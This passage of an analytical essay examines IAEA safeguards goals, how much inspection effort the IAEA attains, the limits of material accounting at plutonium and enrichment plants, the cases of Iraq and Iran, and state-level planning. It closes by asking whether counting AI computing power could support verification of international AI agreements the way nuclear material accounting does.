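(The full rows for power reactors do not quite add up, so those figures may be slightly off.)

The IAEA also gave partial scores. To earn one for quantity, inspectors had to complete the checks that covered the most likely ways of diverting material. To earn one for timeliness, they had to make the required checks in more than 70% of the periods when at least one SQ was present, and could not overrun the deadlines for stocktakes and for resolving anomalies by more than 30%. Inspectors could therefore miss three of twelve monthly checks at a plutonium store and still earn a partial score for timeliness. At about 5% of the facilities with direct-use material (some 14), they did not earn even a partial score for quantity.

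Inspectors did better where the material was most dangerous. Of the 276 facilities, 58 held unirradiated direct-use material, and inspectors fully attained the quantity component at 93% of those. Subtracting these from the total gives about 87% for the rest. This is consistent with the IAEA putting more effort where the danger is greater.

The 2000 report analysed every shortfall without naming the facility or the country. FDD describes the remedies, which included sturdier instruments, new ways of measuring and more cooperation from governments and operators, so the usual causes were probably equipment failures, material that inspectors couldn't measure well, and obstacles at the plant. A missed goal is not evidence of diversion, because inspectors may miss it when a camera fails at a spent-fuel pool, even though all the fuel is still there.

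In its report for 2010, the IAEA merged the two components into a single count of facilities where it had met its objectives and stopped giving separate results for direct-use material. Adding up its tables shows that it met its objectives at 92% of power reactors, but at only 79% of enrichment plants and 79% of conversion and fuel plants. Enrichment, conversion and fuel plants handle bulk material, which is harder for inspectors to account for.

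The report for 2015 gave no attainment figures, but it did show how much time inspectors had spent. At enrichment plants in states with a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol, for example, they spent 1,707 person-days, up from 433 in 2010. Iran was in this group and probably accounts for much of the increase. The figures the IAEA publicised for 2025 are also counts of activity. Xinhua reports that inspectors worked in 191 states and collected nearly 1,000 samples, and that the agency acquired more than 2,800 satellite images.

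FDD accepts that the reports had to change once the IAEA began planning for whole states, but wants the attainment figures back. The IAEA has to protect confidential information about plants, and a list of weak spots would help a diverter. But the 2000 report gave totals and reasons without identifying anyone, so confidentiality alone doesn't explain the change. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the 88% has risen or fallen.

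### The limits of accounting at a large plutonium plant

At a large reprocessing plant, inspectors could complete every required check and still not know from the accounts whether several bombs' worth of plutonium was missing.

A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year would separate ten times as much as the small plant in Cochran's example. If the standard error of its yearly balance (the typical size of the gap that measurement errors alone produce) is 1% of throughput, it equals 80 kg, or ten SQs.

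Inspectors need a threshold above which they treat material unaccounted for (MUF) as suspicious. If nothing is missing, the MUF varies around zero and exceeds 1.645 standard errors about one year in twenty. With a standard error of 80 kg, inspectors must set the threshold at about 132 kg (1.645 × 80) to limit false alarms to 5%.

If a state takes M kilograms, the MUF varies around M instead. For it to exceed the threshold 95% of the time, M has to be another 1.645 standard errors higher:

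M = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 ≈ 3.3 × 80 = 264 kg

The state would have to take 33 SQs before the yearly balance revealed the loss with 95% confidence. If it took only one SQ, the chance of setting off the alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if it took nothing. Cochran concludes that a state could divert an SQ without detection in about a month at a large plant, or about a year at a pilot plant.

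Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in a 1990 paper on plants that handle plutonium in bulk. More accurate measurement would help, but probably not enough. Halving the measurement error to 0.5% would halve the detectable loss to 132 kg. To detect the loss of one SQ with the same confidence, inspectors would need a standard error of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of throughput.

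Inspectors could also draw up a balance more often, such as every month. The plant separates about 667 kg in a month, so a 1% error is 6.7 kg and inspectors could detect a loss of about 22 kg, or just under three SQs. This helps a lot against a state that takes a large amount at once, but less against one that takes a little every month. If the errors in different months are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and inspectors could detect a loss of about 76 kg over the year. If the errors all come from the same badly calibrated instrument, they add up in full and the detectable loss returns to 264 kg. These calculations also leave out the error in estimating how much plutonium is still inside the equipment at the end of each month.

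Defenders of inspection at these plants add that inspectors use cameras, seals and process monitoring as well as the accounts. *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities* (Curtis, Gitau and colleagues, 2013) defines process monitoring as tracking material, equipment and operations through measurements such as flow rate, pressure and temperature. The instruments may belong to the inspectors or be shared with the operator. At a reprocessing plant, they could show that a tank had emptied at an unexpected time. The IAEA also keeps inspectors continuously at Rokkasho, Japan's large reprocessing plant.

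These measures have an advantage over accounting because they can detect the act of removing plutonium. A camera covering an exit is no less likely to record a cask if the plant doubles its throughput. But the probability that such measures would detect an 8 kg loss is hard to estimate, because it depends on whether planners have thought of every way out and whether the state, which controls the plant, can falsify what the instruments record. Miller's argument shows that accounting alone can't meet the goal of one SQ at a large plant. With monitoring added, inspectors may well meet it, but they can't demonstrate this with the same kind of calculation.

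Process monitoring is also expensive. Curtis and colleagues studied three types of facility where the IAEA mostly uses other measures: low-enriched fuel plants, laboratories that examine used fuel, and smaller research reactors. At a fuel plant, for example, a camera and a radiation sensor could count the trays of uranium pellets entering a furnace, and inspectors could compare the count with the declared output. Curtis and colleagues concluded that the cost would probably discourage the IAEA from using such systems at these facilities, but that they might be worth designing into new ones.

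### Why enrichment plants strain the ranking

An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel holds natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium, all of which the IAEA classes as indirect-use material. But the plant has the equipment to enrich that uranium into direct-use material. If inspectors looked only at the material, they would give the plant a one-year deadline and a high SQ, and would underestimate what its owner could make there.

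The standard measure of enrichment effort is the separative work unit (SWU). The work needed for a given amount of product is:

work = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)

where the amounts are in kilograms, and V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)) for uranium with enrichment x, written as a fraction. With tails at 0.3%, enriching natural uranium to 90% takes about 193 SWU per kilogram of product. The table shows how much of this work has already been done in other materials. The last column gives the time to make one SQ at 90% in a small plant with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year.

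| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Time to make one SQ | IAEA timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | None | 13 months | One year |
| Uranium at 4% | 66% | 4 months | One year |
| Uranium at 19.75% | 90% | 5–6 weeks | One year |
| Uranium at 60% | 98% | 9 days | One month |

These times are calculated for an ideal plant. A real one would need extra time to set up and fill with gas. Even so, the three materials that share a one-year goal differ greatly in how soon a state could use them. Enriching uranium to 4% for reactor fuel already takes two-thirds of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons-grade uranium at 90%.

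Cochran quotes Miller's analysis of the risks at plants that use centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium isotopes. A state could secretly use a declared plant to make highly enriched uranium or extra low-enriched uranium, build a hidden plant, or openly take over the declared plant and convert it.

In the early 1980s, Australia, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on the basic inspection method for centrifuge plants, which became known as the Hexapartite approach. Inspectors do some checks outside the cascade halls, which hold the centrifuges. For other checks, they enter the halls with an element of surprise. A centrifuge plant can settle into a new mode of production within hours. An operator who knew the date of every visit could make highly enriched uranium between visits and switch back in time, but surprise makes this much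 riskier.

The plant owners also worried that inspectors making surprise visits to the halls might learn how the centrifuges worked. The design is a commercial secret, and it would help anyone who wants to build a hidden plant. The six countries tried to balance this concern against the need for surprise, but the IAEA has had technical difficulties with visits to the halls at particular plants.

Unannounced inspections also lose some of their value when inspectors are delayed at the gate. Curtis and colleagues list possible delays, such as waiting for an escort, for safety training, or for a guard who knows what to do. Some would be genuine, but inspectors may be unable to tell which. During random inspections, they can compare what they see with figures the operator has already posted to an electronic mailbox, which makes it harder for the operator to change its account after inspectors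 arrive.

In 1995 the IAEA added environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces near the centrifuges, and laboratories analyse the particles they collect. Some uranium almost always escapes from the equipment, and the analysis is precise enough to detect particles more enriched than the operator has declared. Miller thought this had greatly improved the IAEA's chances of detecting illicit production, because an operator who switches back to making reactor fuel cannot easily remove every particle.

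Sampling doesn't help if the operator makes more low-enriched uranium than it declares, because the extra particles look the same as the legitimate ones. Miller wrote that the IAEA could not verify a centrifuge plant's separative work capacity. The operator could understate this capacity, wait for inspectors to leave after their monthly visit, and then feed in undeclared uranium. A hidden plant that started with the resulting low-enriched uranium would need only about a third of the capacity required to start with natural uranium.

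Hidden centrifuge plants are hard to find. Miller estimates that one with a capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would cover about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts of electricity. It would release very little uranium, because the equipment runs under vacuum and leaks mostly draw air in. An inspection schedule based on declared material does not help inspectors find such a plant, however closely they watch the declared ones.

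### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. It kept highly enriched uranium fuel for research reactors at its Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, near Baghdad. Inspectors visited the centre regularly and found nothing missing.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave IAEA inspectors much wider access. They found that Iraq had been developing several ways to enrich uranium, including centrifuges and large electromagnetic machines, and had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

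Better accounting of the declared fuel would not have revealed Iraq's enrichment programme, because the programme used uranium that Iraq had not put under safeguards. Inspectors could have met both components of their goal at every declared facility, every year, while the programme continued.

Iraq also planned a diversion of the kind the goals were designed to detect. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from fuel under safeguards and make one bomb. The bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 halted the programme, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. If the plan had gone ahead, the timing of the next inspection would have mattered a great deal. The goals therefore covered a real danger in Iraq but missed the larger one, undeclared work, and the IAEA responded by looking for signs of such work across the whole state.

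### Iran since June 2025

In Iran the IAEA knew what it needed to check and how often, but it lost access. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates the country's stock of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing its nuclear facilities. Most was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use:

| Enriched up to | Uranium as hexafluoride | Most it could amount to in SQs |
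|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 kg | 0.6 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 kg | 4.0 |
| 20% | 184.1 kg | 0.5 if just under 20%, 1.5 at 20% |
| 60% | 440.9 kg | 10.6 |

The last column is calculated from the IAEA's SQ values. For the most enriched part, 440.9 kg × 0.6 gives 264.5 kg of uranium-235, and one SQ is 25 kg. This part makes up 5% of the total weight but about two-thirds of the SQs. Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty that has produced and accumulated such material.

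News reports usually say that Iran's 60% stock would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, a figure based on the SQ. By the NRDC's estimates, which Cochran reproduces, a designer with low technical skill would need 16 kg of highly enriched uranium for a 20-kiloton explosion. Iran's stock would come to about 280 kg if enriched to about 93%, enough for 17 such bombs before processing losses.

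Before the attacks, the IAEA was inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. It had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg, so inspection was working well by the standard of the material goals. But since February 2021 inspectors have had no access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so the IAEA does not know how many Iran has. A state that already has uranium at 60% would not need many. In principle, a hundred of the machines Miller assumed for his hidden plant, each with a capacity of 5 SWU a year, could do the remaining enrichment for one SQ in about three months.

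The IAEA stopped inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June 2025 it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes what followed. In a letter of 30 July, the agency reminded Iran that the IAEA's timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium was one month and that verification was therefore overdue. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. By Iran's count, the agency carried out 11 inspections between late August and 11 November, but Iran did not admit inspectors to any of the bombed facilities. Iran also had not sent the required written report on the state of those facilities and their uranium.

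Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025. In early February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to up to 20% and 60%. Inspectors could not visit the site to see what the vehicles were doing. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped again. They resumed in June, but only at the Bushehr power station.

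When the IAEA circulated its latest report on Iran on 13 November 2026, inspectors had been unable to verify the country's highly enriched uranium for 17 months, so the monthly check was about 16 months late. The IAEA assumes that turning a uranium compound into weapon parts takes at most three weeks, and the gap in verification was more than twenty times that long. Inspectors had also missed the one-year goal for checking the low-enriched uranium.

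The latest report says the IAEA "is not able to conclude" that Iran has not diverted declared material. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* also describes the agency's growing concern about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing started. They still have not seen it, and the IAEA does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

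Inspectors visited the Bushehr power reactor, which burns Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, twice in the three months before the report. Inspection in Iran has become nearly the reverse of the ranking, because inspectors regularly check this reactor but do not check the 60% uranium.

The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg of that uranium remains at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Even if this is right, the location and condition of up to 240 kg, or nearly six SQs, are still unknown.

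Each side blames the other for the gap. In Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, Iran's ambassador in Vienna says the attacks caused the loss of knowledge. He objects to demands that Iran give details of its materials and sites while under threat of further bombing. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States reply in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that inspection duties are not negotiable. They say the IAEA has made clear that no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors out.

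Iran is right about how the gap began, and a government that expects more air strikes has a reason not to reveal where its uranium is. But Iran also prolonged the gap by refusing access to the bombed sites during the months of calm in late 2025. Any system that ranks material by danger has the same weakness, because the stock inspectors most need to locate is also the one an enemy would most like to bomb. An accurate report on that stock can therefore put the state at risk.

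The timeliness goal gave the IAEA a clear standard, so it could call the verification overdue less than seven weeks after inspections stopped. Governments were much slower. The Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks, because of undeclared material and activities at undeclared sites, but it did not report Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The four Western governments say the Board waited to give Iran more chances to comply. The Security Council is unlikely to take concrete action, because Russia and China both voted against the resolution and can veto any measure there. On 19 November, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the four governments had again pressed Iran to let inspectors return and had accused it of "stonewalling".

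## Why did the IAEA stop ranking by material alone?

After inspectors found Iraq's hidden enrichment programme in 1991, the IAEA began to study each country's nuclear industry as a whole. This improved its chances of finding hidden work and changed how it judged declared material. Spent fuel is less dangerous in a country that cannot extract the plutonium than in one with a reprocessing plant, yet the original SQ and timeliness goal were the same for both.

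### Programme 93+2 and the Additional Protocol

The IAEA's Board took the first steps. A timeline in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) shows that in 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to ensure that all nuclear material in a state with a comprehensive agreement was under safeguards. In 1993 the Board said it was essential to verify that North Korea's first declaration was complete as well as correct.

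That year the IAEA started Programme 93+2, named after its first year and the two years it was supposed to take. The staff sorted possible reforms by whether existing agreements allowed them. In 1995 the Board approved the measures that needed no new powers. The others became the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

Four US national laboratories studied what the new work would require. In *End User Needs for Enhanced IAEA Safeguards Information Management Capabilities*, Badalamente, Anzelon and colleagues (1994) expected the IAEA to receive far more information than before, most of it qualitative. The team working on Iraq already had more documents than it could manage. The researchers also reported that the evaluation needed to judge whether a state had undeclared activities was "not seen as quantifiable". The IAEA could calculate how many cans of plutonium to measure for a 90% chance of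 finding a dummy, but it had no similar formula for finding a secret plant.

A state with an additional protocol must declare its uranium mines, its plans for the nuclear industry, its manufacture of certain nuclear equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material, as well as its nuclear material. It must also say where it keeps material exempted from ordinary safeguards, such as the kilogram of plutonium that the 1972 template allows it to exempt.

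The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access" to places that routine inspections don't cover, including closed-down facilities and factories with no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to take environmental samples at any location they name. If the state can't let them in, for instance because the land is private, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a neighbouring site or in some other way.

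No state has to adopt the protocol, so a government with something to hide can decline it. Australia was the first to bring one into force, in December 1997, and by the end of 2000 only 18 were in force. The number of states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol reached 127 by the end of 2017 and 137 in 2024, so growth has slowed. Larrimore wants governments to recognise the protocol as a standard that every non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty should meet.

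### The broader conclusion

In return for accepting the protocol, states wanted the IAEA to say each year that they were keeping their promises in full, and not only that their declared material was still in place. In this statement, which the IAEA calls the broader conclusion, it finds that all nuclear material in the state "remained in peaceful activities". It first drew the broader conclusion for a state in 1999.

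To reach it, IAEA staff compare everything they know about a country and look for contradictions. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory, lists the tests. The uranium the country mines, imports and stores must match what its declared programme would use, and its imports of special equipment must fit that programme. Environmental samples must agree with the declared work at each site. Staff must also have examined every plausible route to a weapon and resolved every serious question.

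The broader conclusion rests on finding no indication of diversion or undeclared work, so its value depends on how hard the IAEA looked and how much it could see. Larrimore recalls that the agency thought it important to be very careful after the discoveries in Iran and Libya in 2003 and 2004. That caution may help explain why 61 states with protocols were still waiting for the conclusion in 2024.

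### Fewer visits under integrated safeguards

During the negotiations on the protocol, non-nuclear-weapon states insisted that the IAEA should not just add new duties to the old ones. States with large nuclear industries already felt over-inspected. The IAEA also expected more facilities to inspect and little more money. It therefore designed integrated safeguards, which combine the measures in the comprehensive agreement and the protocol and reduce some routine checks in states that have the broader conclusion. It put the first state's plan into practice in 2001 and completed the general framework in 2002.

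| | Before | Under integrated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness goal for spent fuel at reactors | Three months | One year |
| Timeliness goal for fresh fuel containing plutonium at reactors | One month | Three months |
| Inspections a year at a power reactor without such fresh fuel | Four | One |
| Groups of similar facilities | Inspectors visit every one each year | Inspectors visit a random selection |

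The IAEA lengthened the goal even though the conversion time for spent fuel was still one to three months, because it assumed it would probably detect a state's secret preparations for reprocessing. In effect, it expected to detect the effort when the state built the plant, rather than when it stole the fuel.

If that assumption fails, a state that took spent fuel the day after the annual visit could finish its weapon parts 9 to 11 months before inspectors noticed the loss. Under the old goal, inspectors would have noticed within two months of the parts being finished. If the Oak Ridge estimate of four to six months to build a crude reprocessing plant is right, a state could build the plant, take the fuel and make the parts between two annual visits. Satellite images, reports of unusual purchases or samples from complementary access might reveal the plant in time, but the IAEA can't put a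 reliable probability on that, whereas it could calculate the value of the checks it gave up in exchange.

The IAEA did not make the same reductions at enrichment and reprocessing plants. Rosenthal and colleagues give two reasons. These plants can quickly produce unirradiated direct-use material, and the IAEA thought its chance of finding a hidden workshop making the weapon itself was too low in a country with such a plant.

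Random selection reduces the number of visits while leaving every operator at some risk of inspection. Suppose a country has ten similar reactors and inspectors visit four at random each year, without announcing which ones in advance. A government that diverts fuel from one reactor has a 40% chance of an inspection there that year. If it diverts fuel from two, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of them rises to 67%.

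According to Rosenthal and colleagues, integrated safeguards have reduced field inspection by roughly 40% overall since 2002. In Canada, which has many power reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plants, the reduction was 70%. Power reactors' share of the IAEA's inspection effort fell from 45% in 1999 to 25% in 2016. If total effort fell by 40% over about the same period, inspectors cut their work at reactors by two-thirds and their work everywhere else by less than a fifth.

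Most of the saving therefore came from the places where plutonium is hardest to use, and plants that handle separated plutonium took a larger share of the remaining inspection effort. In this respect, the reform followed the ranking of materials more closely than the old system had. Many people at the time wanted inspectors to be "less like accountants and more like detectives", and the IAEA spent much of the saved effort at its headquarters, where analysts studied satellite images, scientific papers and trade data.

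### How the IAEA plans for a whole state

Integrated safeguards still used a standard plan for each type of facility. In 2011 the IAEA began to replace these with plans for each country, called state-level approaches. A group of specialists at the IAEA follows each country and draws up its plan. Two invented countries with identical power reactors show how this works. Each reactor's pool holds 400 spent fuel assemblies, with about 5 kg of plutonium per assembly, and its fresh fuel is uranium enriched to 4%. Country A has no other nuclear plant, while Country B also has a large reprocessing plant. Both have additional protocols and the broader conclusion.

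The specialists begin by mapping every plausible route to one SQ of weapon-usable metal, a step called acquisition path analysis. They consider what the country could do technically and ignore what its government might want. Country A has four main routes:

- take two spent assemblies, extract the plutonium in a hidden plant and turn it into metal;
- take four fresh assemblies, enrich their uranium in a hidden plant and turn it into metal;
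- irradiate undeclared uranium in the reactor, then extract the plutonium in a hidden plant;
- use undeclared uranium and hidden plants from start to finish.

Each route includes at least one hidden enrichment or reprocessing plant. Country B has the same four routes and some shorter ones. It could take separated plutonium from the declared plant, or secretly run diverted spent fuel through that plant. It would then need only a hidden workshop to make the metal.

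Next, the specialists set technical objectives, which are the things inspectors and analysts should be able to detect, such as the removal of spent fuel or the construction of a reprocessing plant. They rank an objective higher if it concerns material close to weapon use, if it blocks several routes, and if the IAEA has an effective way to meet it. In Country A, finding a hidden reprocessing plant would rank high because two of the routes always need one. In Country B, the most urgent objectives would be to detect the loss of separated plutonium and the misuse of the declared plant.

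The IAEA then sets a "performance target" for each objective, such as a required chance of detection. Suppose two of the 400 spent assemblies in Country A are dummies. Under the usual sampling rule, inspectors have to check 274 assemblies for a 90% chance of noticing, but only 118 for a 50% chance. Planners can argue for the lower target where a thief would also need a hidden plant that analysts have some chance of finding.

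The last step is to choose the checks. How often inspectors make them depends mainly on how quickly the state could complete the route, and how thorough the checks are depends on the objective's rank. The IAEA then sets out the work in an annual plan.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | Spent fuel through a hidden plant, 1–3 months once the plant exists | Separated plutonium, 1–3 weeks |
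| Most urgent objective | Find a hidden reprocessing plant | Detect loss of plutonium or misuse of the declared plant |
| Inspection at the reactor | Once a year | Perhaps every three months |
| Inspection elsewhere | Complementary access as needed | Continuous at the reprocessing plant |
| Routine person-days a year | About 5 | About 940 |

The person-days come from Dougherty and colleagues' estimates for reactors and large reprocessing plants. They allow 9 person-days for the reactor, including 4 for quarterly visits that Country A no longer needs. The rest of the table is illustrative because the IAEA keeps its real plans confidential.

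The two reactors hold identical fuel, so a ranking by material alone would treat them alike. Planners have a reason to watch Country B's fuel more closely, because it could process stolen fuel without building anything new. By far the largest difference between the two countries comes from separated plutonium in bulk, which the old rules also ranked highest. The state-level approach changes how much attention the less dangerous materials get, but still ranks the most dangerous ones highest.

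### The six state-specific factors

The IAEA also adjusts each plan for six factors, and it has promised its members that it will use no others:

- the type of safeguards agreement, and which conclusion the IAEA has drawn;
- the country's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities;
- the technical abilities of the national or regional authority that accounts for nuclear material;
- whether the IAEA can use particular measures there, such as remote cameras or random inspections at short notice;
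- how the state cooperates, for example whether its reports arrive on time and inspectors can get in;
- the IAEA's own past experience in the country.

The agreement can affect inspection effort more than anything at the reactor. If Country A had no additional protocol, the IAEA could not draw the broader conclusion, so inspectors would still visit the reactor every three months and spend about 9 person-days a year there instead of 5.

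A plant's location also affects how it can be inspected. Inspectors already inside the European Union can cross its internal borders freely, so they can arrive at a plant with little warning. Rosenthal and colleagues contrast this with countries where border controls reveal well in advance that an inspector is coming. A plan that relies on random visits would work badly there, so the IAEA would have to schedule more ordinary inspections.

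Some of the factors, such as cooperation, are hard to measure. The IAEA can count late reports, but punctuality is only a small part of cooperation, and there is no formula for how many visits good cooperation should save. The 1972 template has the same weakness, but under the Safeguards Criteria, facility type and material largely determined the amount of inspection. The state-level approach relies more on the judgement of IAEA staff.

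### The dispute of 2012–2014

Before settling on six factors, the IAEA discussed several ideas that went further. In 2009 one of its officials suggested considering whether a state accepted non-proliferation norms and had shown commitment to them. Other specialists proposed giving states credit for a long record of good behaviour. Rosenthal and colleagues object that intentions are impossible to measure and can change quickly. A new government might inherit its predecessor's good reputation along with its plutonium.

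Another concern was that the IAEA could misjudge a country's abilities. If a state's industry seemed too weak to build a secret enrichment plant, the IAEA might inspect its natural and low-enriched uranium less. But that state might still be able to build one by buying designs and equipment through smugglers.

At the Board's meeting in June 2012, several governments opposed the plans, with Russia, Brazil and Argentina objecting most forcefully. Some feared that IAEA officials would make subjective or political judgements about them. States without an additional protocol also feared that the IAEA would use the new method to impose the protocol's duties on them anyway. Opponents complained that the IAEA had not explained clearly how the method would work or how it would stay within the agency's legal powers. The United States and several other countries supported the plans.

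That September, the General Conference, where all member states sit, asked for an explanation. The Director General replied in the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013). Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, wrote that the report met a "decidedly vitriolic response" and that some governments used the occasion to question measures in place since the early 1990s. Arms Control Law's *VERTIC Paper on the IAEA GC Safeguards Resolution* (2013), a post on a legal blog that had criticised the report, was glad that so many states had objected to including language on the state-level concept in that year's safeguards resolution. In the final text, the Conference noted the report and the Director General's plan to write a fuller one, and insisted that safeguards stay non-discriminatory and rest only on objective factors.

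The IAEA's staff then held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014. The supplementary document that followed said that the six factors were objective and that the list was complete. It also promised that the IAEA would not judge a state's intentions, and that the method would not create new rights or obligations, replace the additional protocol, or move inspection effort from one group of states to another. The General Conference welcomed these assurances in September 2014.

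Russia was not satisfied, and at an IAEA symposium that October its delegation argued that member states, not the staff, should set the main rules of inspection. It said that some factors still depended on opinion and could lead to "collective biased thinking for political pressure against certain countries". It also wanted the IAEA to reveal the origin of any information from third parties and defend that information openly before the Board.

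Russia had political reasons to object. According to Robert Einhorn, a former US State Department official, the Russians believe that the United States and its allies use intelligence to dominate the IAEA. Rosenthal and colleagues add that Russia was already unhappy about the Board's decision to report Syria to the Security Council and about the 2011 bombing of Libya. As a nuclear-weapon state, Russia also has little at stake in how many routine inspections it receives.

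But the complaint about opinion is partly justified, whoever makes it. The 2014 list leaves out commitment to non-proliferation norms, the most subjective of the earlier proposals. It keeps cooperation, so the IAEA could mark a government down for arguing with inspectors about their legal powers. Because each plan is an internal document, other governments can't compare plans to check whether the IAEA treated similar states alike. This was easier to check when inspections followed common rules for each type of facility.

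The IAEA's guiding phrase was "differentiation without discrimination", meaning that it may treat two states differently if their circumstances differ, as long as it applies the same test to both. This standard is reasonable, because visiting Country A and Country B equally often would not treat them equally if their circumstances differ. But outsiders have to trust the IAEA to meet it.

Russia's demand that the IAEA name the sources of third-party information is harder to defend. Governments would probably stop sharing intelligence, and outside tips have been important. In 2002 an Iranian dissident group reported that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a reactor at Arak. IAEA staff then visited the sites, and in 2003 the Director General reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and the places where it stored and processed it. The tip mattered because inspectors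 could check it. An accusation they can't check should count for much less, and the Board has good reason to ask how the IAEA tested the information it received.

### Savings and workload since 2014

In 2014 the IAEA had plans for 53 states, all under integrated safeguards. It finished updating them in 2016, according to NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit. Rosenthal and colleagues count plans for 62 states with the broader conclusion by the end of 2017, but for only two with a protocol that were still waiting for the conclusion. They found it unclear what a state-level plan would involve for countries without the broader conclusion. These countries include the hardest cases, whereas the method saves the most effort where the IAEA is already confident that nothing is hidden.

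Rosenthal and colleagues report that the new plans saved less money than many people had expected. The number of planned inspections fell slightly, but the overall cost did not. Integrated safeguards had already made the easy reductions, and when inspectors visit a reactor only once a year, there is little left to cut. Country-by-country planning also requires paying analysts. Rosenthal and colleagues think any large future savings are more likely to come from new technology.

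Meanwhile, the number of facilities under safeguards rose by 15% between 1999 and 2016, and the IAEA told its members in 2014 that its resources were not keeping pace with its workload. It carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in 2025, an average of about 16 per state. Countries with hardly any nuclear material need far fewer, which leaves more for those with reprocessing or enrichment plants.

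## Can computing power be counted as plutonium is?

To copy the nuclear method, AI inspectors would need a counterpart to the significant quantity, meaning something they can measure and a threshold for how much of it matters. Computing power is the strongest candidate, but the term can mean either a stock of chips or the compute used to train a model. Inspectors can list the chips in a company's buildings much as they list drums of uranium. Training compute measures work the chips have already done, so once training ends, inspectors would have to estimate it from the records and the model.

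*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) organises its survey of ten methods around two violations that match this distinction. An unauthorised data centre has more computing capacity than an agreement allows, while an unauthorised training run could take place in a legal data centre.

### Chips and operations

A simple product links the two quantities:

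training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed in use × seconds

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, has drafted a treaty that limits both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains the proposal, and the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets out a version article by article. According to the website's notes to *Article V*, sixteen H100s, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, would perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years if they ran at half their top speed.

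A stock of chips is more like an enrichment plant than like plutonium. Plutonium taken from a store is missing when inspectors arrive, but chips used for a banned training run are all still there. A complete and accurate inventory of chips therefore shows how much training a developer could have done, but not what training it did.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the task much as the IAEA separates declared from undeclared material. Inspectors would check that declared uses of large numbers of chips follow the rules, and that no chips on that scale are used without being declared, in known data centres or hidden ones. One option for known data centres is "compute accounting". Inspectors would use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a site did, then compare the total with the jobs its operator declared. Any gap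 between the two would be the equivalent of "material unaccounted for" in nuclear inspections.

Counting computing power would run into the same problem as accounting for plutonium at a large reprocessing plant. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, running at half their 16-bit speed, performs about 1.6 × 10^27 operations a year. If inspectors could measure that total to within 1%, the error would still be 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is sixteen times the largest training run that MIRI's draft would allow. To detect a single run of 10^24 operations from the yearly accounts alone, they would have to reduce the error to about 0.06%. The 1% figure is only an illustration, because developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the necessary devices.

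Baker and colleagues propose supplementing the accounts with six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. As with cameras at a plutonium plant, the extra layers may well make detection likely, but nobody can calculate the probability.

### Adding up different chips

Chips vary in speed, so inspectors need a common unit. *Article II* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies uses the H100-equivalent, which is 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The unit works rather like the effective kilogram, because weighting each chip by its performance lets inspectors add different chips together.

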